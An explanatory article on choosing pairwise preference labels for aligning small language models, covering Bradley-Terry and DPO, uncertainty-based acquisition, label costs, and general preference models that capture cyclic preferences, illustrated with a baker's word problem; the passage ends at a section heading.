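# Active learning from pairwise preferences with calibrated uncertainty for aligning small language models

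## What a preference label is and why its cost matters

Active learning from pairwise preferences trains a language model on relatively few judgements of its answers by choosing which judgements to collect. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Developers first train it on a large body of text, and then usually on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then align it, which means training it further to bring its answers closer to what its users want. One common alignment method samples two answers to the same prompt, has a judge choose the better one and trains the model on that choice. The judge may be a person, a stronger language model or a program that checks answers.

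Each verdict takes time or money, so a developer has a label budget, the number of comparisons the judge can make. How best to use that budget is an open question for small language models, here meaning models of up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A preference model that estimates its own uncertainty looks suited to the task, as does a training loss that accepts graded scores, where the usual loss accepts only a win or a defeat. No published study appears to have combined the two on a small model, so the case for combining them has to rest on results for each one separately.

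### Four answers to one problem

Take a school word problem. A baker packs seven boxes of twelve rolls and sells 29 rolls; how many rolls are left? A small model, sampled four times, might produce these solutions:

- A multiplies 7 by 12 to get 84, subtracts 29 and reaches 55, in two short lines.
- B also reaches 55, but adds up the boxes one at a time and restates the question twice on the way.
- C sets up the right calculation, then writes 7 × 12 as 74 and ends at 45.
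- D adds 7 and 12, takes the result from 29 and gives 10.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it and a label that records which answer a judge preferred. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), developers commonly generate a few answers per prompt and then label either one pair or every pair. With four answers, labeling every pair requires six labels.

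The label only ranks one answer above the other. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. A judge who prefers C to D gives useful information about method, even though neither solution is fully correct.

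To learn from such labels one needs a model of how they come about. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ one score $r(x,y)$ and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats". If the scores of A, B, C and D are 2, 1.5, 0 and −1 (invented values), the six pairs come out as follows.

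| Pair | Score gap | Chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 | 62% |
| C against D | 1.0 | 73% |
| B against C | 1.5 | 82% |
| A against C | 2.0 | 88% |
| B against D | 2.5 | 92% |
| A against D | 3.0 | 95% |

Adding 10 to all four scores would change nothing in the table, because only the differences between scores matter. Giving each answer one score also forces a consistent ranking, so the model cannot represent majority verdicts that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general preference model, which replaces the single score with a vector for this reason.

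### From labels to a training loss

The older way to use preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first fits a separate reward model, which predicts the scores $r$, and then trains the language model by trial and error to produce answers with high predicted scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut that removes the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal as RLHF:

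$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before alignment. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The penalty is needed because the scores are reliable only for answers like those the judge has already compared. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

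The best possible $\pi$ has a closed form. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the goal turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The term with $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a divergence cannot fall below zero, so the maximum lies at $\pi = \pi^*$. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

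$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a probability that depends on nothing but the two language models. Write $\theta$ for the parameters in training and $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the implicit reward, the part of the score that survives. With $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one, the loss is the average negative log probability of the observed labels:

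$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The implicit reward acts as the score that a separate reward model would otherwise supply, and anyone with both models can read it off.

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the judge prefers A to C. Before training, the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted chance that A wins is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes A about 7.4 times as likely as before and cuts C to 37% of its old probability. The implicit rewards become 0.2 and −0.1, A's predicted chance of winning rises to 57% and the loss falls to 0.55.

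Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. Apart from $\beta$, the weight is the probability of the wrong order under the current implicit rewards, which is 0.5 at the start of the example and 0.43 after the step. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without the weight can make the model's output degenerate. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore barely changes the model, even if its label was expensive.

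Preference labels determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so an implicit reward can rank A above C on the baker's problem but cannot show whether either is better than an answer to another problem. Before the first update, the implicit reward is zero everywhere, so it cannot help choose the first pairs.

### The active learning loop

DPO in its original form works on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Active learning gathers the pairs in rounds instead, so that what the model has learned can steer what the judge looks at next. The formal definition in *CoAct* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine labels, starts from a pool of unlabelled prompts and a small initial set of labelled pairs, and runs in this order:

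1. The current model samples several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. An acquisition rule, a formula for how useful a label would be, ranks the candidate pairs.
3. The judge labels the pairs at the top of the ranking.
4. The new labels join the old ones, and the model trains on the enlarged set.
5. The loop returns to the first step with the updated model.

Active learning stops when the budget runs out or the model is good enough. Textbook active learning usually draws on a fixed pool of candidates, such as a collection of unlabelled photographs. Here the model generates the candidates, so the pool changes as the model does. After a few good rounds, solutions like D should become rare and comparisons between two correct solutions should become common.

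*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that matched an ordinary RLHF system trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. It takes 64 prompts at a time, samples sixteen answers to each, and sends the judge one of the 120 possible pairs per prompt. The model had 9 billion parameters, slightly above the range of interest here, and the judge was simulated by a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tenfold saving came from both choosing pairs and updating the model as labels arrived, neither of which the ordinary system did. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million labels by extrapolating from fitted curves. Selection by itself may save much less. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares chosen pairs with random ones at equal budgets and finds that choosing pairs offers little advantage.

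### Two kinds of uncertainty

A natural first idea is to label the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. The lecture slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the standard argument for this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one label is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. This product is largest at $p = 0.5$. In the table above, it is 0.235 for A against B and only 0.045 for A against D. The slides give 80% of annotation cost as the possible saving from well-chosen comparisons, but this is their own figure, not a general result.

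Yet the comparison of A with B is a poor one to pay for. Both solutions are correct, and some teachers like brevity while others like to see every step. A thousand labels would give a good estimate of the share of teachers who prefer each solution, but the next verdict would still be close to a coin toss. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which *Model-Based Preference Optimization* (Truong) defines as uncertainty from randomness in the data that more data cannot reduce. It is common in preference data. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement between human labellers at only 60 to 75%.

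A fifth solution, E, uses $n$ for the number of rolls that remain. These and the 29 sold rolls must together fill the seven boxes, so E solves $n + 29 = 84$. The solution is sound, but if no solution labeled so far resembles it, the preference model may again predict something near 50%, this time because it has too few similar examples to learn from. A handful of labels on solutions of this style would resolve the uncertainty. Truong calls this kind of uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with more data, epistemic.

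A single predicted probability cannot distinguish the two cases, but predictions from several models can. Suppose a developer fits five preference models to the same labels from different random starts. For A against B, all five predict a chance near 60% that A is preferred. For A against E, they predict 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The averages are similar, but the second set of predictions is much more spread out, and a label can reduce that spread. Asghari and colleagues choose pairs using a similar measure of spread across a hundred small networks built on one shared model. In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the least spread was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" against "Neutral."

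Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what the developer records. If each label came with the name of the teacher who gave it, part of the disagreement over A and B would become predictable. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore the uncertainty that more labels *of the same kind* would not reduce.

Win-or-lose labels also hide how noisy a judge is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale for each prompt, so that the probability becomes $\sigma(\text{gap}/\text{noise})$. A gap of 0.5 with noise 1 and a gap of 2 with noise 4 both give 62%, so repeating the comparison cannot distinguish a small gap judged carefully from a large gap judged carelessly. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people give unsure, unreliable answers both when two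 items are nearly identical and when they have almost nothing in common. An acquisition rule that looks for predictions near 50% will select both kinds of pair. All of this assumes that the predicted probabilities can be trusted, a property called calibration.

### Why small models are a case of their own

The compute needed to train on each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with 1 billion parameters can go through about nine rounds of retraining with the compute that one round takes at 9 billion. Asghari and colleagues tried a variant that retrains from scratch after every 25,600 labels, and they note that shorter intervals help but soon become computationally demanding. Short intervals are practical on a small model. Sampling also takes less compute, which permits a larger pool of candidates per prompt.

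Preference labels may improve small models less than larger ones. In *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to three models and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of ten. Mistral-7B gained 0.34 points, the 1.8-billion-parameter Danube2 gained 0.07 and the 500-million-parameter Danube3 lost 0.02. The researchers give limited capacity as the likely reason. This is plausible, but the three models differ in more than size, and a change of 0.02 is hard to distinguish from no change.

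The paper's own remedy suggests that limited capacity only partly explains the result. Its method, ADPA, first aligns a larger teacher model with DPO. For each next token the small model might generate, it then computes how much alignment raised or lowered that token's probability in the teacher, and it trains the small model towards the tokens whose probability rose. LLaMA-3.2-1B, with 1 billion parameters, scored 3.34 after supervised fine-tuning and 3.40 after DPO. With ADPA, on the same preference data and with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, it reached 3.88. The small model could therefore improve more than it did with ordinary DPO, and it seems to need more detailed feedback than one verdict on a whole solution. However, part of the gain must come from what the teacher had learned before alignment, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of the more detailed feedback.

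The value of a label also depends on the candidates. A label on the baker's problem is most informative about correctness when the sample contains at least one right and one wrong solution. If each sampled solution is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, four samples contain both kinds with probability $1 - q^4 - (1-q)^4$. At $q = 0.5$ that is 88%. At $q = 0.1$, a realistic rate for a small model on a hard problem, it is 34%, and most batches contain only wrong solutions like C and D. With sixteen samples, the probability rises to 81%. A developer with a weak model can therefore get useful pairs more often by sampling more solutions before spending anything on the judge.

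### What a label costs

Published prices for human labels are rough and inconsistent. *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post, uses 30 to 67 US cents per pair. *Ch12. Synthetic Data*, a set of reader's notes on the RLHF Book, gives 1 to 10 dollars, and under one cent for an item that a model produces. In *frontier model post training*, from the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimates, partly from rumour, that Meta probably spent 10 to 20 million dollars or more on preference data for one Llama model. Labels that require expertise cost more, and *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, identifies expert domains and domains with few resources as those where cost is the biggest problem.

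Even rough prices show when selection is worthwhile. If it cuts 200,000 labels to 20,000, it saves between $54,000 and $1.8 million with human judges. With a model judge at one cent per label, it saves $1,800, from which the developer must subtract the cost of the computation used to rank the pairs. According to the Stanford slides, active learning should be most worthwhile where annotation is expensive and the budget is below 10,000 labels.

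The cheaper judge also makes a different kind of error. The Manning edition of the RLHF Book gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. A model judge that always favours longer solutions would choose B over A every time. Its labels would look consistent, and a preference model trained on them would become very confident in the mistaken view that longer solutions are better.

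An automatic answer checker costs almost nothing per label once someone has written it and supplied the correct answers. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, observe that most tasks lack the rule-based signals available in mathematics and coding, and that learning rewards from data matters most for those tasks. On the baker's problem, a checker that compares the final number with 55 settles four of the six pairs, ranking A and B above both C and D. It cannot order A and B, which are both right, or C and D, which are both wrong. It would also pass a solution that reached 55 by a bad method. In mathematics, then, a paid judge is useful mainly for assessing the quality of an explanation and giving credit for a sound method with a slip in it.

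## Choosing a preference model: one score per answer or a general model

A judge of explanations weighs several qualities at once, so the verdicts may not fit a single ranking. For example, three solutions to the baker's problem are all correct, but A multiplies and subtracts in two lines, B adds up the boxes one at a time, and E solves an equation. A teacher might rank them as follows (the rankings are invented).

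| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | A | E | B |
| Clarity to a beginner | B | A | E |
| Method | E | B | A |

If the teacher prefers whichever solution wins on more criteria, A beats E on brevity and clarity, E beats B on brevity and method, and B beats A on clarity and method. These preferences form a cycle, even though each criterion on its own ranks the three solutions from best to worst. Before collecting any labels, a developer has to decide whether the preference model should be able to represent such cycles.

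### Why one score per answer rules out a cycle

To favour A over E, the Bradley-Terry model needs $r(A) > r(E)$, and the other two verdicts need $r(E) > r(B)$ and $r(B) > r(A)$. Together these would put $r(A)$ above itself. The probabilities run into the same obstacle. Under Bradley-Terry the score gap equals the log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and the gaps around any loop cancel:

$$\big(r(A)-r(E)\big) + \big(r(E)-r(B)\big) + \big(r(B)-r(A)\big) = 0.$$

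The odds around a loop must therefore multiply to one. If each verdict in the cycle has a 70% chance, its odds are 7 to 3, and the product of all three is 12.7.

Training still produces scores in such a case. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that it finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the pairs in the data. With equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, the closest fit gives A, E and B the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If the judge has labelled only A against E and E against B, the model fits both at 70%, adds the two score gaps and predicts that A beats B with 84% probability, when B actually wins 70% of the time. The choice of pairs thus affects what a model of the wrong form learns. An acquisition rule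 that looks for uncertain outcomes would also tend to skip A against B, because the model is already fairly confident in its prediction.

Pukdee and colleagues show that one score per answer is always enough when the dataset's builder draws the winner from one source and the loser independently from another. A maths dataset that pairs a random correct solution with a random wrong one comes close to this, and it contains no preference cycles for a more general model to capture.

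### A vector for each answer

The general preference model (GPM) comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. A language model reads the prompt and one answer, and a small output layer turns its final hidden state into a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of $2k$ numbers, scaled to length one. Two vectors then give a score for the pair, and the sigmoid turns that score into a win probability:

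$$s(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \mathbf{v}_i^{\top} D(x)\, R\, D(x)\, \mathbf{v}_j, \qquad p(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)\big).$$

The matrix $R$ never changes. It has $k$ copies of the block $\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $D(x)$ stretches or shrinks each block by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and a second small layer computes those amounts. If $(a, b)$ stands for the two numbers of an answer's vector that belong to block $l$, and $\lambda_l(x) \ge 0$ for that block's scale, the score multiplies out to

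$$s(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(b_i^{(l)} a_j^{(l)} - a_i^{(l)} b_j^{(l)}\big).$$

Swapping the two answers flips the sign of every term, a property called skew-symmetry. The probabilities of the two verdicts therefore add up to 100%, and an answer compared with itself has a 50% chance of being preferred.

With one block and the vector $(1, r)$, the score reduces to $r_i - r_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of length $2k$ can reproduce any set of pairwise log-odds among $2k$ answers, so four solutions to one problem need at most four numbers each. They hope that separate blocks will come to capture separate qualities, such as correctness and style, and that the scales will weight them to suit the prompt, but win-or-lose labels don't force this to happen.

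### The smallest case

With $k = 1$ every answer is a point on a circle, $\mathbf{v} = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and the score depends only on the angle between two points:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = \lambda \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

If B is at 0°, E at 120° and A at 240°, then A is 120° ahead of E, E is 120° ahead of B, and B, counting past 360°, is 120° ahead of A. With a scale of $\lambda = 1$, each solution beats the next with a score of $\sin 120° = 0.866$, or a probability of 0.70. A sine never exceeds one, so at this scale no answer could have more than a 73% chance of beating another. With $\lambda = 3$, the score rises to 2.60 and the probability to 0.93. During training, Zhang and colleagues also multiply every score by ten, which allows predictions close to certainty.

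The circle can also represent an ordinary ranking if the answers are close together on it. For example, we can divide the four scores from the earlier table (2, 1.5, 0 and −1 for A, B, C and D) by ten to get angles in radians, and set $\lambda$ to 10. The score for A against D is then 2.96, compared with 3 under Bradley-Terry, and both give about a 95% chance that A is preferred.

This flexibility means the model needs more labels. Suppose again that the judge has labelled only A against E and E against B, many times, and that A beat E 70% of the time and E beat B 70% of the time. On a circle with $\lambda = 1$, a score of 0.866 fits an angle of 60° as well as one of 120°. The angle from B to A could then be 120°, 180° or 240°, which makes A's chance of beating B 70%, 50% or 30%. Distinguishing these cases requires labels on A against B or on similar pairs. A single fitted model would give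 only one of these answers, while a posterior, a probability distribution over the model's parameters, could assign probability to all three.

### One model call per answer

In a third design, a language model reads both answers together instead of giving each its own score or vector. This pair model can represent cycles, but it needs one call per pair. Sixteen answers to a prompt require 120 calls, or 240 if the developer wants both orders, because a pair model's output often depends on which answer comes first. The general model needs sixteen calls, one per answer, and then computes each of the 120 pair scores with a few multiplications. An acquisition rule that ranks every candidate pair therefore needs little more compute with the general model than with Bradley-Terry.

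The general model adds few parameters. If the hidden state has 2,048 numbers, a Bradley-Terry output layer has 2,048 weights, and a general model's layer that produces six numbers has 12,288. The layer that sets the scales adds a similar number. The language model has perhaps 2 billion. Memory and compute therefore hardly affect the choice on a small model, and the extra labels that the general model may need matter more.

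### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Its four parts cover ordinary chat, hard chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning (code and maths solutions). The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly, using the vector length with the best average for the general model.

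| Base model | Preference model | All four parts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it (2 billion) | Bradley-Terry | 74.85 | 83.04 |
| Gemma-2B-it (2 billion) | General, 6 numbers | 82.29 | 88.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion) | Bradley-Terry | 90.56 | 96.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion) | General, 8 numbers | 91.90 | 95.44 |

These figures come from the final version of the paper. The workshop draft of *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2025) claimed a margin of up to 9.1% on the same test.

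Cycles alone cannot explain the large gain at 2 billion parameters, because a single pair cannot contain a cycle, so one score per answer is enough to order any RewardBench pair correctly. The general model may be easier to train on data that mixes several standards of quality. The prompt-dependent scales do not seem to be the reason, since with vectors of two numbers the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 80.33 with them and 80.39 without. The factor of ten may contribute, since the loss the paper gives for Bradley-Terry does not include it. At 8 billion parameters the advantage shrinks to 1.34 points, and on reasoning Bradley-Terry beats the general model at every vector length tried.

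A second experiment tests cycles directly. The public dataset UltraFeedback contains separate ratings of answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues looked for triples in which A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and C beats A when the criterion changes again. They built four sets of 216 to 363 examples this way and trained Gemma-2B-it on each for 50 epochs. The general model ordered 100% of the pairs correctly on all four sets, while the Bradley-Terry model ordered 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9% correctly.

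The paper's description of the Bradley-Terry result as a random guess is a little harsh, because any ranking of three answers in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right. That makes 67% the maximum, and three of the four results are fairly close to it. The general model's perfect score confirms that it can represent a cycle, as expected from the mathematics. The score is little evidence of how often real judges produce cycles, because the researchers created these by switching the criterion from pair to pair without telling the model.

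### From pair scores to a trained language model

A language model needs a training signal for each answer, and a general model supplies scores only for pairs. General Preference Optimization (GPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose alongside their model, averages. In each round the current language model $\pi_t$ samples $K$ answers to a prompt, and each answer receives its mean score against all of them:

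$$\hat s(y_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s(y_i \succ y_j \mid x).$$

Training then minimises the squared difference between $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_t(y \mid x)\big)$ and $\hat s(y)/\beta$. This pulls the implicit reward, measured against the previous round's model, towards the average score. The formula should also include a normalising term, like the $\log Z(x)$ in DPO, but the researchers set it to zero.

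When preferences form a cycle, an answer's average score depends on how often the other answers are sampled. If A, E and B each make up a third of the samples, each beats one of the others by 0.866 and loses to the other by 0.866, so all three average zero and training doesn't change their shares. If A's share grows to half, B's average rises to 0.22, because B beats A, and E's falls to −0.22, so training then favours B. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the average of the successive models approaches a mix of answers that no other mix beats, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. For a symmetrical cycle, that mix is one third of each answer.

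The results in practice were mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general prompts judged by GPT-4 Turbo. With 8-billion-parameter preference models, GPO won 41.5% of comparisons using the general model and 38.6% using Bradley-Terry. But answers averaged 3,249 tokens under the general model, against 1,969 under Bradley-Terry, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this, was 39.0% for the general model and 40.4% for Bradley-Terry. With 2-billion-parameter preference models, the corrected rates were 37.7% and 42.2%. On MT-Bench, the language model's score fell from 8.03 to 7.54 with the larger general model and rose to 8.26 with Bradley-Terry. The researchers suggest that the general model rewards comprehensive answers,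 which may be true, but the corrected win rates give no sign that the extra length made the answers better.

### Keeping the blocks apart

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* attributes such problems to collapsing the blocks into one number too early. Its method, GPRL, builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers and rates each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean. For each block separately, GPRL averages an answer's scores against the other seven answers in its group, subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. It adds the blocks together only after these steps. A monitor also tracks each block's share of the variation between answers. If one share grows far beyond its starting value, a controller cuts that block's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

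From the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with answers of 1,600 tokens on average. GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward reached 41.9%. The number of blocks made a large difference:

| Blocks $k$ | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44.2% |
| 2 | 51.9% |
| 3 | 56.5% |
| 4 | 56.2% |
| 6 | 55.7% |

One block can represent a cycle, as the circle shows, but the method did little better than Bradley-Terry with only one. The gain from the second and third blocks must therefore come mostly from representing several qualities at once. Part of the gain also depends on the training method, since normalising all blocks together gave 52.3% and switching off the controller gave 52.8%. The prompt-dependent scales contributed nothing because the main runs fixed them all at one.

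The evidence for mathematics is thin. The paper reports no dedicated maths benchmark. GPRL led GRPO with Bradley-Terry by 2.84 points in the maths and data category of WildBench, a set of real user requests. The paper describes this lead as a side effect of training on other material, not a substitute for an answer checker. Dividing by the standard deviation could harm training on maths. If all eight solutions to a problem are correct, a block that tracks correctness varies only through noise, and the division magnifies that noise to the same size as every other signal.

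### Splitting rank from cycle

A general model with few blocks can fail to represent a ranking and a cycle together, as the baker's problem requires. The wrong solution C should lose to A, E and B, which form a cycle among themselves. This is impossible on a circle, because C loses to all three only if they lie within the half circle ahead of it, and three answers that form a cycle never fit inside a half circle. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for the reverse case, where one answer beats every member of a cycle. This requires at least two blocks, and for any fixed number of blocks there is some cycle that no single answer can beat in full.

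Their remedy, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds a Bradley-Terry score to the general model:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big) + \mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W\, \mathbf{v}_j,$$

where $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix like $R$. The justification is a theorem from game theory that any skew-symmetric score splits in exactly one way into a ranking part and a purely cyclic part. Suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over E, 2 for E over B and 0.5 for B over A. Averaging each solution's log-odds over all three solutions, itself included, gives A 0.5, E 0 and B −0.5. The gaps between these averages are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and subtracting them from the original log-odds leaves 1.5 on every link, a perfect cycle. A comes first in the ranking part even though it loses to B.

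If the three solutions were equally common, GPO would use the averages in this example as its training signal. The cyclic part would then improve predictions about pairs without affecting which answer the language model is trained to produce more often. It affects training when some solutions are more common than others, as when A made up half the samples and training favoured B.

Huang and colleagues report that the hybrid improves on both simpler models on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, for example by 1.23% with Gemma-2B-it as the base. They also report a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, well above runs with either simpler model. However, the hybrid run also used a new training method, which starts with the ranking part and gradually adds the cyclic part, so the choice of preference model may not explain the whole gain. For a small model with few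 labels, the more useful idea may be the hybrid's structure, which gives correctness its own score and uses the cyclic part only to account for what is left.

### Cycles from a mixture of orderings

Pooled labels can form a cycle even when no judge has cyclic preferences. If three teachers share the labelling in the earlier table of criteria, and each cares about only one criterion, then every teacher has a consistent ranking. Yet two of the three prefer A to E, two prefer E to B, and two prefer B to A, so the pooled labels form a cycle in which each preference holds 67% of the time. A general model with one block would fit those probabilities exactly, with a scale of 0.8. Pair counts alone are not enough to tell whether the cycle comes from one judge's preferences or from pooling several judges.

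Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that many cycles in language models' choices arise in this way. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings. The researchers first tested whether one ranking plus random noise could produce the observed inconsistencies. In nearly all cases it could not, even within a single wording and order.

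They then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which treats each choice as based on one of several hidden score lists, picked at random, or with some probability on a coin toss. The mixture predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley-Terry model did, but this comparison did not include the general model. On the sacrifice dilemmas, the effective number of lists ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The higher figures are less certain because, on artificial data, the method reliably recovered up to four lists but did worse with five.

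A developer can check whether a mixture of rankings could explain a cycle by adding up its three win rates. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three links, so under a mixture the win rates add up to at most two. Three links of two thirds (about 67%) reach that limit. Three links of 93% add up to 2.79, which no mixture can produce if the judge picks a ranking without regard to the pair being compared. The artificial cycles of Zhang and colleagues, with every link at 100%, exceed the limit because the criterion changed with the pair. The preferences of the teacher who counts criteria also exceed it.

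A mixture and a general model call for different uses of the label budget. If an apparent cycle comes from three teachers who disagree, recording who gave each label separates it into three ordinary rankings, and the developer can decide whose taste the model should follow. If one teacher truly has cyclic preferences, recording who gave each label does not remove the cycle. The mixture of Chawla and colleagues cannot replace the general model in its current form, because it gives each of 50 fixed items its own scores and cannot rate a new solution. To rate new solutions, it would need one scoring layer per hidden list on top of a language model.

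### When the general model is worth it in mathematics

Preferences based only on correctness cannot form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Correctness puts every solution on one scale, even with partial credit for a sound method. When an automatic checker supplies the labels, one score per answer is therefore enough, and the general model would use labels to learn that no cycles exist.

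A fallible judge can still produce cycles about facts. City populations have one true order, yet OLMo 3 7B compared them as if it were using almost five different rankings. A small model that judges mathematics may be similarly inconsistent about which solution is correct. Bradley-Terry is the safer choice for such questions because it forces the verdicts into one order and averages some of the errors away, whereas a general model would reproduce them.

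The case for the general model therefore rests on comparisons between solutions with the same result, where clarity, length and method can each give a different ranking. Before committing to the general model, a developer can test for cycles there by having one judge label all three pairs in a sample of triples of correct solutions. If Bradley-Terry holds and the labels are independent, at most a quarter of the triples should be cycles, the rate that coin tossing would give. A clearly higher rate is good evidence against one score per answer. A lower rate proves less, since many triples with an obvious ranking can mask a few real cycles. A hundred triples require 300 labels, a noticeable share of a total of a few thousand, but those labels can also be used for training.

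If the test finds cycles, a reasonable design for a small model is a separate score for correctness, taken from the checker where possible, plus one or two cyclic blocks for style. None of the experiments above tested that combination on mathematics. With only a few hundred labels or no sign of cycles, Bradley-Terry is the better starting point, because each label on one pair also helps estimate preferences for other pairs.

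## Adding uncertainty to the preference model

Ordinary training returns one set of weights, even when many other sets would have fitted the labels almost as well. A Bayesian model keeps all of them and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights $\theta$ before any labels arrive, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed labels:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_{n} \sigma\big(s_n(\theta)\big).$$

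Here $s_n(\theta)$ is the winner's score minus the loser's score in comparison $n$, given weights $\theta$. Normalizing the product gives the posterior. The posterior has no closed form because of the sigmoid, and a language model with 2 billion weights is far too large for exact posterior sampling. Practical methods differ in which weights they treat as uncertain and in how they approximate the distribution over them.

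### A Gaussian over the last layer

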